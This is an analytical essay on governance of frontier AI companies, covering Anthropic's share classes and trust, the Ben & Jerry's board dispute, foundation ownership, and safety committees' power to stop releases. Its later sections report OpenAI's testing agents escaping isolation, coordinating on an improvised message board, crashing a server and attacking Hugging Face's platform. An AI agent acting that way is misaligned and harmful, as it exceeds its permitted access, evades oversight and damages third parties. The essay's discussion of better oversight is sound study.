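| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors; generally no other votes |

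The general vote covers most matters that come before shareholders, including the election of every director the trust does not elect. The single Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of this vote, however many other shares exist. If the Class A shares have A votes in total, then:

votes of the Class F share = A × 0.501 ÷ 0.499

When there are 10 billion Class A votes, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issues another billion Class A shares, the founders' share rises to about 11.04 billion votes. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta, by contrast, depends on shares he owns, so he would lose votes by selling them. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic's founders keep their votes whatever their financial stake, and Anthropic knows of no close precedent among listed companies.

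No founder controls the Class F share alone. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority, currently four of the seven, decides how the LLC votes the share. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, would need two other founders to vote with them. This protects Anthropic from a single erratic leader, although the seven may tend to agree, having worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group.

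Unlike the trustees, the founders have money at stake. Together they hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly 13 percent of the company. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If they all keep that pledge, they will own less than 3 percent of Anthropic while controlling half the vote. But each founder's remaining fifth is worth about $4 billion at the listing price, so even if they are sincere, they do not meet the definition of a mission guardian.

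Class N shares carry no general voting rights, which keeps Anthropic's largest business partners from voting for directors. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock after the listing, all of it Class N. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public sale. Microsoft, by contrast, can vote its OpenAI shares to remove directors there. Anthropic's partners still have leverage through the computing power they supply. If they sell their shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and regain their votes.

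Because outsiders can choose most of Anthropic's directors through the trust, the company is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put one of its founders, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried.

### Two votes on a seven-seat board

Press accounts of the listing documents divide the board's seven seats into three groups:

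| Seats | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 3 | Shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1 percent of the vote |
| 1 | The trust, with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control |

The trust formally elects four of the seven directors, but it can choose only three of them freely. The founders can choose three and can probably veto the trust's candidate for the fourth seat, which it would need for a majority. Outside investors can't choose any. Those who joined from 2023 onwards used to elect one director, but none of the five share classes now gives them that right.

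Suppose this board votes on the eight-week delay, and the founders want to launch while the trust's three directors want to wait. If the first six directors each side with whoever chose them, the vote is three to three and the seventh director decides. Both sides had to accept her, so she is probably someone neither side considered an opponent. The trust can win only by persuading a person the founders' committee has approved.

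The founders' position improves if the seventh seat is empty. Under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie in favor of release. If that rule survived, the founders would have little reason to fill the seat quickly when the trust proposed a candidate they disliked. If it did not survive, the result depends on the wording of the motion, because a tie defeats any motion, whether to delay the launch or to approve it. A company that wants a tie to block the release of a dangerous model should therefore require the board's approval first, rather than let managers proceed unless the board objects.

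To dismiss the chief executive, the trust's three directors would also need the seventh director's vote. The 2025 charter withheld the extra vote from a chief executive with a conflict of interest, so Amodei could not have used it to save his job, but a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway.

Suppose that the founders and the trust both want to wait, and that the investors are furious about the $400 million. All seven directors could support the delay. The outside investors could not replace any director even if they all voted together, because they have less than half of the general vote and no vote on the trust's directors. They could still sell their shares, or sue if they met the statutory threshold. In this situation the structure protects deliberation better than any other arrangement at a large AI company, except possibly OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety.

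Anthropic acknowledged in its listing documents that the trust's and the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

The trust will not necessarily be more cautious than the founders, and the structure gives neither the founders nor the trust's directors a duty to prefer delay. The founders left OpenAI partly over safety, while the directors the trust has chosen are mostly experienced executives who may be more used to shipping products than to holding them back. If the founders wanted to wait and the trust's directors wanted to launch, the same seventh vote would decide the dispute.

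### Who can overrule the trust

Under Anthropic's original design, most changes to the trust would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change or remove the trust's powers without the trustees. The company called these provisions a "failsafe" for an experiment. It made the required majority grow as the trust gained power, but did not publish the size of the majorities required.

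This secrecy led critics to suggest in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. If a few large investors held enough stock, they could abolish the trust if they objected to its decisions, and the trustees would know this. Amazon and Google had invested billions in the company, and the public did not know how many votes those investments carried.

Later evidence weakened the criticism. On one reading of the charter of March 2025, shareholders could override the trust in two ways. The first required 85 percent of all voting stock, so holders of slightly more than 15 percent could block it. The second required three groups to agree: holders of 75 percent of the founders' shares, half of the shares from the first large funding round, and 75 percent of the other voting preferred shares. If the seven founders held equal amounts, any two of them could block this route, since together they would have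 28.6 percent of the founders' shares. Neither Amazon nor Google had any voting shares. Outside investors could have removed the trust on their own only if the founders held very little of the voting stock.

loops found no override in the charter that Anthropic adopted shortly before the listing. The charter allowed the company to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several share classes. loops concluded that the shareholders' power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement. If so, the listing would not have removed it, because Anthropic can amend its charter without changing the agreement. It therefore remains uncertain whether shareholders still have this power and what majority they would now need to use it.

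According to Mowshowitz, the listing did give insiders a way to overrule the trust, if the founders and employees act together. Class E shares seem to serve this purpose. They carry votes only on special matters, and employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged a thousand shares therefore has more influence than a colleague who kept them. This is a clever way to favour people with less to gain, although an employee who pledges half of her shares can still profit from the rest.

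The founders therefore need the employees' support to set the trust aside, and the employees could refuse. But in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board, which suggests that employees would rarely do so. Anthropic's staff also work for managers who answer to the founders, and many joined because they admired the founders. Employees are a better check when a few founders want to abolish the trust for money and most of the staff believe in it.

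The trust can replace at least three directors without anyone's permission, and nobody outside the company can easily stop it. But it is nearly powerless against four or more united founders, who can deny it a dependable majority on the board and, if it wins a vote anyway, ask the employees to help overrule it. The trust is strongest when it works with a divided group of founders, because three reliable votes on the board could then decide the matter.

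UA.News relays the opposite concern from some critics, that the founders' votes and the trust's powers together leave public shareholders with too little say. Those shareholders knew the terms when they bought, and they can sell. The public, which bears most of the risk in the eight-week case, did not choose that risk and has no way to exit. Still, the concern has merit, because investors who cannot replace the board also cannot correct it if the founders and trustees are bad at running the company.

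### When the founders leave

The Class F share ends once most of the founders have left, and the employees' Class E shares expire with it, according to Mowshowitz. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1 percent. If only four were left while the share was still in force, three of them could direct half of the general vote.

After the share ends, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust does not. Anthropic has prepared for this by dividing the future board into three similar-sized groups with three-year terms, so shareholders will be able to vote on only about a third of the board each year. Companies once commonly used this arrangement against hostile takeovers, but most large US companies have since moved to annual elections because voting every year makes directors more responsive to shareholders. A buyer would need at least two annual meetings to replace most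 of an ordinary board of this kind, and at Anthropic it could not fill the trust's seats.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission ends up with the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This is a weak safeguard, because those provisions let directors balance the purpose against profit more or less as they see fit.

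The trust will thus gain power as the founders lose it. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but only well after the company expects AI to be improving itself faster than people can follow. If that is right, the founders will make the most dangerous decisions before the trust takes over. A designer who wanted such a trust to take control sooner could end the founders' majority on a fixed date or when a model first crosses a stated level of danger.

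The founders' departure would probably also end the insiders' power to overrule the trust, which depends on the founders and on Class E. The shareholders' failsafe of 2023 would then be the only known way to change the trust without its consent. If Anthropic has dropped that failsafe, four or five trustees who choose their own successors would select most of the board, and nobody else could replace the trustees.

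## Deciding who can remove the guardians

Guardians whom investors can dismiss may give way just when the company needs them, while those nobody can dismiss may make serious mistakes, lose interest in the work, or pursue their own aims. Anthropic's trustees could be in either position, depending on whether the 2023 shareholder override survived the company's listing.

Most of the direct evidence about guardians whom investors cannot dismiss comes from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. Fried and Reiter rely mainly on its history and use OpenAI's November 2023 crisis as a second example.

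### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed that a board it did not control would protect the brand's progressive social mission. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. Independent directors held the other nine, and they elected each other and their successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could have one of them removed.

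The board had primary responsibility for preserving the social mission, directed the company's charitable giving, and could stop the chief executive from using or licensing the brand in ways it reasonably judged would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and chose the chief executive, who managed the staff, so the board could forbid some acts but employees did not have to take orders from it.

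For two decades, Unilever and the directors settled their disagreements in private. The board says Unilever dropped a plan in 2008 to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. The directors sometimes considered suing but never did in those years.

The open conflict concerned Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s and sold it in Israel and the occupied West Bank. In July 2021 the board, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in the West Bank, and Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that the brand would stay in Israel by other means. The board told NBC it had not agreed to this.

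In response to the decision, at least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's shares, senators called for an investigation, and Zinger sued. Fried and Reiter report that the company lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

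It is unclear how much of this the boycott caused. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and Fried and Reiter cite a headline attributing the fall to rising commodity prices. By Gioino's count, the states sold almost $1 billion of shares, less than 1 percent of a company then worth about $150 billion. The boycott clearly cost Unilever money and took up a great deal of management time, but the $10 billion figure is better read as an upper limit on the boycott's effect in those first weeks than as an estimate of it.

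The boycott also failed. In June 2022, before the licence expired, Unilever transferred the Israeli business to Zinger, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. He can now sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

The board sued, and settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with its consent, and later $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. An arbitrator upheld Unilever's refusal to fund the first groups she picked. In November 2024 the board sued again over missed payments and blocked public statements.

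### How the owner replaced the directors anyway

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. Within about two months, Magnum had emptied nearly every seat on Ben & Jerry's board that it had no right to fill. It changed the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which immediately made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign.

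The directors see this as the end of a long campaign to "censor, intimidate and purge" the board, as they put it in their May 2026 complaint, quoted in BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). They say Unilever broke the agreement of 2000 first by selling brand rights that were the board's to protect, blocking statements about Gaza and Donald Trump, and removing a chief executive because he supported the company's activism. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, joined the lawsuit after its funding stopped. Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reports that the foundation's president, Liz Bankowski, accused Magnum of turning the governance structure into a weapon. Unilever denies censoring anyone and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily. Magnum says its changes follow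 the merger agreement.

On 21 August 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf (*Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, Claims Journal, 2026). Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the company had added the directors improperly (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

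Fried and Reiter nevertheless classify the board as "fully insulated", meaning that investors had no way to disarm it. They answer in a footnote that the legality of Magnum's changes is in dispute, and that everyone behaved for more than four years as if the directors were unaccountable. This fairly describes how the two sides behaved from 2021 to 2025. But the purge showed that the removal rule, which protected the directors from dismissal, did not stop the owner from rewriting the qualifications for the job. A charter that protects guardians also has to fix their terms, the conditions for serving and the number of seats, and require the guardians' consent to change any of them. It should also state that the guardians can go to court over a breach, and who pays their lawyers.

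### What an ice cream maker can show about AI

The part of the argument that applies best to other companies is that when neither pay nor the threat of replacement keeps guardians on course, the structure depends entirely on their judgment, which can change as new people take the seats. The first independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had served quietly on its old board. Their successors, chosen by them and later directors, took the company into a dispute that nobody had foreseen in 2000. Fried told Gioino that a designer has to imagine successors "who are not as congenial" as the people now in place.

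The claim that the guardians defeated their own mission is weaker. The boycott failed because Unilever overrode it, which the board says Unilever had no right to do. One could just as well conclude that the guardians had too little power, since they could announce a policy but not carry it out.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the historical social mission, which the company's articles call "nonpartisan" and which covered matters such as sustainable farming, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk. If they are right, the directors still deserve serious criticism for pursuing an aim of their own, but the failure of that aim did not damage the mission they were supposed to protect.

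Cohen and the company also disagree about whether the mission has suffered since the directors left. Cohen says the brand has gone silent. A company spokesperson points to recent stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights and to a new flavour with an anti-authoritarian theme, according to Food Processing's *Ben & Jerry's Shows its New Social Activism* (2026). The founders have since explored making the brand employee-owned, but Magnum replied that it was not for sale, as Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports.

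Counting OpenAI in 2023, Fried and Reiter have two cases of fully insulated guardians, and both ended in a crisis. If the cases were independent and such guardians failed 50 percent of the time, the chance of two failures in two cases would be 25 percent. With a failure rate of 30 percent, it would still be 9 percent. Two cases therefore cannot show that such boards usually fail, and one of these boards worked tolerably for twenty years before its crisis.

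The two industries also differ. The Ben & Jerry's dispute was about politics, not a dangerous product, so it is weak evidence of how well guardians judge technical risks. Most of the harm fell on a parent company far larger than the brand, whereas guardians at a frontier developer would mainly endanger their own company. Fried and Reiter accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, and they take no position on whether society is better off with insulated guardians at OpenAI. Their paper is most convincing as a warning to investors. A loss that is unacceptable to shareholders may still be worthwhile for the public, as in the eight-week case.

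### The argument for a kill switch

Fried and Reiter's remedy is a shareholder override, which they call a kill switch. They expect it to work mostly without anyone using it, because guardians who know that investors can remove them will drop their more extreme plans. Investors would be unlikely to use it when humanity was really in danger, because they would either not want to or fear public anger and government intervention. The override would therefore mainly threaten guardians who behave unreasonably. Fried and Reiter concede that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

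Investors cannot easily tell a justified delay from an unreasonable one. Suppose that over several years guardians insist on ten delays like the one in the eight-week case, each costing $400 million to avoid a one in fifty chance of disaster, and that the reviewers' estimates are right every time. If the company had launched on schedule all ten times, the chance of no disaster would have been 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. So the guardians would have cost investors $4 billion, and there would probably have been no disaster without the delays. The guardians would still have been right to insist on them, but they could not prove it, and investors could sincerely believe that they were removing unreasonable people.

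An override is safer if the people voting on it have to see the evidence first. The guardians could have the right to send shareholders a written defence, with an outside evaluator's opinion where the test results are too sensitive to publish. Without this, the override would not protect guardians from investors who are wrong but don't know it.

Nobody has yet used an override of this kind at a frontier developer. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's structure would need to work for 10 or 15 years before others might copy it. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to found AI companies, adopted neither guardians nor an override.

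### Companies that foundations own

In northern Europe, foundations that no investor can dismiss have controlled large companies for generations. The Carlsberg Foundation dates from 1876 and controls the brewer through its votes. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which the physicist Ernst Abbe set up in 1889, owns the optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77 percent of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk, with about 28 percent of its shares. The long survival of these companies suggests that insulation from investors does not by itself ruin a company.

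Much of the research comes from Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared listed Danish companies and found that those owned by foundations performed no worse than the rest. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other kinds of owners. Supporters of the model often quote this group's finding that about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of others.

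That gap probably exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership, because founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded. Many foundations' statutes also restrict the sale of the company, so it is less likely to disappear in a takeover, as many healthy companies do. The finding on performance is more useful here. It does not show that foundations make companies better, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that owners nobody can dismiss will reliably do damage.

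Fried and Reiter reply persuasively that most of these foundations want their companies to make money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation uses the company's dividends to support medical research and other causes. The Hershey Trust, which holds roughly 80 percent of the votes in the chocolate maker, uses its income to run a school. More profit serves both the foundation and the other shareholders. But at a frontier developer, the guardian's purpose may require the company to earn less. The long record of foundation ownership therefore shows that insulation is tolerable when mission and profit agree, but not whether it is tolerable when they conflict.

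The Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian, is closer to an AI guardian in this respect, because it exists to protect the paper's editorial independence rather than to earn money. Its trustees have kept the paper independent since 1936, through long periods of losses. But the trust has no outside shareholders, and a large endowment pays for the losses. Insulated guardians can also disappoint people who share their mission. In December 2024 the trust agreed to sell the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, even though journalists at both papers had gone on strike to prevent the sale.

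In 2025 the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk showed how quickly such a body can act. The company had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak. In October, after the foundation and the board disagreed about how many directors to replace, the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. In November the foundation used its votes to elect its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, to chair the company's board as well. The other shareholders could not have stopped this. The episode shows that insulated guardians are not always passive, but the foundation intervened over commercial performance, so it does not show that the foundation would act as firmly for a cause that cost money.

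It also removed some of the separation between the foundation and the company. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, studied about a hundred Danish companies and measured how separate each foundation's board was from the company's management, for example by whether different people served on the two boards. Greater separation correlated with better performance. The correlation doesn't establish causation, and the companies were not AI developers, but the finding gives some support to the critics of OpenAI's two overlapping boards.

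### Rules between the two extremes

A designer does not have to choose between guardians whom investors can dismiss at will and guardians whom nobody can dismiss.

| Rule | What it guards against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority vote of shareholders | Guardians who have lost the trust of nearly every investor | Nearly every investor opposes a costly decision that is right |
| Delay before a removal takes effect | Removal in anger, or to push through one launch | Reckless guardians do their damage before they leave |
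| Removal only for cause | Dismissal for an unpopular decision | Guardians are honest but incompetent, or the owner finds a pretext |
| Fixed terms | Guardians who stay too long | Guardians choose successors like themselves |
| Court or attorney general decides | Either side judging its own case | The arbiter is slow, badly informed or political |
| Expiry date | A failed design that nobody can undo | Opponents wait, and the protection ends when it matters most |

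Fixed terms and a delay are probably the best pair for a frontier developer to start with, because neither requires anyone to decide whether a particular guardian was right.

Unvoted shares can make a supermajority harder to reach, as they do in a vote to end public-benefit status. An override that looked usable when ten funds owned the company may become impossible once its shares are spread among a million small investors. If a few large holders then buy up the shares, a threshold that once seemed safe becomes easy to reach. The rule should state whether it counts all votes or only those cast, and the company should publish the threshold so that the guardians and the public know how secure the guardians' positions are.

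Delaying a guardian's removal makes it harder for investors to use the removal to change the decision in dispute. If removal took effect after six months, the guardians in the eight-week case would have ample time to finish the tests. Investors could still punish them, but would gain nothing on that launch. To limit the damage from a reckless guardian, a charter could let guardians under notice keep only their power over safety decisions. A delay does not help against pressure that needs no vote, such as the resignation threats at OpenAI in November 2023.

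Removal for cause, which sounds like the fairest rule, requires someone to decide what happened. In September 2026 Magnum filed claims that Mittal had been abusive and had channelled about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that her lawyer called this character assassination over her support for Palestinian rights. Misuse of a charity's money would be good cause almost anywhere, but the company accusing her had already forced her out, and she was suing it. A list of causes in the charter would not settle such a case, so someone whom neither side employs should have the power to find the facts.

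Fixed terms could have prevented part of this dispute. If the 2000 agreement had given each of the nine independent directors a single nine-year term, with one term ending every year, no chair could have stayed for decades. Magnum would then have had no reason to impose a limit on sitting directors. Replacing a majority would have taken five years, too long for anyone to change the board just to win one argument. The terms should not be renewable, because a guardian who wants a second one has a reason to please whoever grants it.

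Fixed terms alone do not stop a board from drifting from its purpose if its members pick their successors. At the Carlsberg Foundation, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, a learned society, elects the board instead. An AI company could let several such bodies each appoint some of its board members, so that no single body could capture the board.

Danish law also puts foundations under a public authority that can remove board members for serious misconduct. In the United States this role falls to courts and state attorneys general, who may have political interests in the outcome. In 2002 the trustees of the Hershey Trust planned to sell their controlling stake in the Hershey Company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might harm the local community, and the trustees abandoned it. *Agency Costs, Charitable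 Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimated from share price movements that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth, not counting whatever the town gained by keeping the company. The attorney general had a personal reason to side with local voters, and another official could have a reason to side with a large employer against its guardians. An arbiter is safer if it can rule only on whether a guardian broke a stated duty, not on whether her decision was wise.

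Expiry dates suit parts of a design that the founders are unsure about. Ben & Jerry's 2000 agreement with Unilever guaranteed the company's charitable contributions for at least ten years. The contributions continued well beyond that, and the foundation was receiving about $5 million a year by 2025, when Unilever cut off the money in a dispute over an audit. A guardian's powers could likewise outlast their guarantee only until the first serious conflict. A designer can avoid this by scheduling a review instead of an expiry date, so that the powers continue unless both the guardians and a large majority of shareholders vote to change them.

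## Giving a safety committee the power and the information to stop a release

Fixed terms and slow removal procedures make guardians hard to dismiss, but do not give them the authority to decide whether a particular launch goes ahead. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that authority, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during internal tests. The incident did not arise from a release, and there is no public evidence that anyone had told the committee about the warning signs.

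### How a right to stop a release works

If the committee had to review every new version of a model, its part-time members would soon be approving releases without reading the material. The committee's rules can instead set a threshold that triggers a review, such as a test result showing that a model could help with a serious attack. But somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed it, and managers who want to launch can interpret an ambiguous result in their favour. Google's agreement with DeepMind had the same weakness. A committee therefore also needs the right to review any model it is worried about, whatever managers think of the results.

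Committee members mostly judge what is in the file they receive, so whoever prepares it has considerable influence over the outcome. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, the Safety Advisory Group determines which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards are good enough. In the eight-week case, the person preparing the file could accurately report that the model had passed every required test and leave out the five reviewers who wanted more. A charter can prevent this by requiring the file to include any objection from the staff who ran the tests, in their own words.

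The company can also reorganise those staff. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI says the team still exists. Whoever is right, a company should need its safety committee's agreement before it breaks up a team that the committee relies on.

The default matters most when the committee is divided or short of members. Suppose a committee of five needs three votes to act. One member is travelling, another abstains because of a conflict of interest, and the other three vote two to one to delay a release. If the company may launch unless the committee objects, it can release the model, because two votes are too few for an objection. If it needs the committee's approval first, it must wait, since only one member voted to launch.

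Requiring approval is safer, but a slow committee can then hold up a harmless product for months. A reasonable compromise is to require approval only above the threshold, with a deadline that any single member can extend once.

### The powers and record of OpenAI's committee

Under the restructuring agreements, the committee oversees the company's safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. Its members act as directors of the nonprofit, so in this role they owe their duty to the mission alone. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

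Under a right of approval, a release waits until the committee agrees, while under a power to halt, it goes ahead unless the committee stops it. The contract presumably settles which applies, but as of September 2026 OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. It also had not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. A model that can break into computer systems must count as one, but it is less clear whether the committee had any say over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

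Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, gave the only detailed public account of its work when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its questions or requests for more data before its final review had delayed models many other times. He said the company had not pushed back.

This is stronger evidence than anything from Meta's Oversight Board, because a frontier developer's safety committee delayed a product. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were involved, why the committee objected, or how long the delays lasted. A week's delay to a minor model would cost OpenAI very little. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

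The informal delays may be the better sign of the committee's power. A request for data can delay a launch only if the company waits for the final review, so OpenAI seems to treat the committee's approval as necessary in practice. The committee could make its record easier to judge, without revealing secrets, by publishing the number and length of delays each year, with a general reason for each. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include information like this in the annual public report that the agreements require.

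All the committee's members are part-time. Any members other than Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board, which will hear from the managers who want to launch.

### Covering training and internal use

By the time a model is ready for release, the company has already trained it and staff may have used it for months. A right to stop releases does not prevent harm during that period, and it may come too late to change how the company built the model. Not For Private Gain cites a rumour that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the committee first objected to such a technique at release, accepting the objection could mean discarding an entire training run.

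OpenAI has two safety policies, but only a breach of the less strict one exposes it to penalties under California's law. The stricter policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers models that the company uses internally, and requires it to stop further development of a model that reaches "critical" capability in areas such as hacking. The other, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, largely covers models that it deploys externally.

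The Preparedness Framework was also out of date. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when it classified Astra as critical in hacking in September 2026. By then it had paused much of Astra's training and testing until the work met stricter security requirements, which was responsible. But every week of waiting cost OpenAI money while it chose the conditions for restarting, and a committee's independent judgment is most useful under that kind of pressure.

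A committee's remit should therefore include reviews before the largest training runs and before staff start using a new model widely. Researchers could reasonably object to a review of every experiment, but limiting reviews to the few most powerful models would avoid most of the burden.

### Anthropic's committee, and a law that would require one

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed to list its shares, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The committee can stop a release only if the board has delegated that power to it, and the board could take that power back.

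If Anthropic needs approval from its two-person committee to launch, either member can block the launch by voting no, but if the committee has to order a halt, both must agree. The members also balance the three interests of a public benefit corporation, whereas OpenAI's committee considers only the mission.

The committee's members, however, are less closely tied to management than most of OpenAI's directors are to their company. If the LessWrong post on Anthropic's structure is right that the trust elected Liddell, then the trust elected both members and could replace one who ignored a danger. Neither made his career in AI research, so, like OpenAI's committee, they need someone who can tell them when a test was inadequate.

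Fan and Nguyen would make such committees compulsory at AI startups, partly because they think the existing voluntary structures are full of conflicts of interest. Such a law would stop a company from dropping an inconvenient committee, and would cover companies that have no guardian. But a law limited to startups would leave out Google and Meta, two of the largest frontier developers. A committee of shareholder-elected directors would also have the same reasons as the board in the eight-week case to approve the launch.

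The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offers a useful precedent from accounting. It requires companies listed in the United States to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires the outside auditor, can engage its own advisers at the company's expense, and must set up a channel for confidential complaints from employees. A law that gave safety committees similar powers would achieve much more than one that only required them to exist.

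### The warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, a large group of agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face's platform, where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that it used only internally was responsible for much of the activity. The table follows the chronology that Not For Private Gain assembled from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

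| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated exchange messages on an improvised board | A team notices the messages in May but does not understand their significance |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to the hacking test | They advise that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | The company patches the server and resumes testing on 7 July |
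| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | The company does not realise that its models are responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The company traces the attack to its own models and says so on 21 July |

Sixty days passed between the first messages and the attack, slightly longer than the delay the reviewers wanted in the eight-week case. The best opportunity to involve the committee came before testing resumed on 7 July. Waiting a few more days would have mattered little, since customers were not waiting for the results. Nothing public suggests that the decision to resume went to the board. If it had, the rule that directors may consider only the mission would have applied, because whether to run a model again after its agents have broken something is clearly a safety decision.

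As of September, Not For Private Gain did not know whether anyone had informed the committee of the earlier failures. The committee's first known involvement came after the attack, when an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. Members may still have known about the earlier failures, since Kolter attends the company's board meetings and might have heard about them there. If the members knew and did nothing, the committee needs better advice or different people. If nobody told them, it needs a rule requiring staff to report such failures.

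A member of the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 testified that she and her colleagues "did not have a high degree of confidence" that they were informed, Courthouse News reported. That board managed the entire business and could demand any document, so giving a safety committee more formal powers would not by itself ensure that it is informed.

The warning signs were probably harder to recognise at the time than they look now. One OpenAI employee conceded that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that staff had got used to them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the company later told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A part-time committee could not investigate 80 incidents properly, but it could insist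 on being told within a day whenever agents escape a test environment, and on approving any restart of the test.

Bonta alleges in a November 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. No court has ruled on the allegations, but the suit names both the Foundation and the company as defendants, so the evidence may eventually show what the committee knew.

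### Staff for the committee, and protection for people who warn it

Part-time directors cannot read incident logs every day, so they need staff to do it for them. The Foundation may borrow staff from the company, but Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee had any. Any borrowed employees would have to return to managers whose decisions they had criticised.

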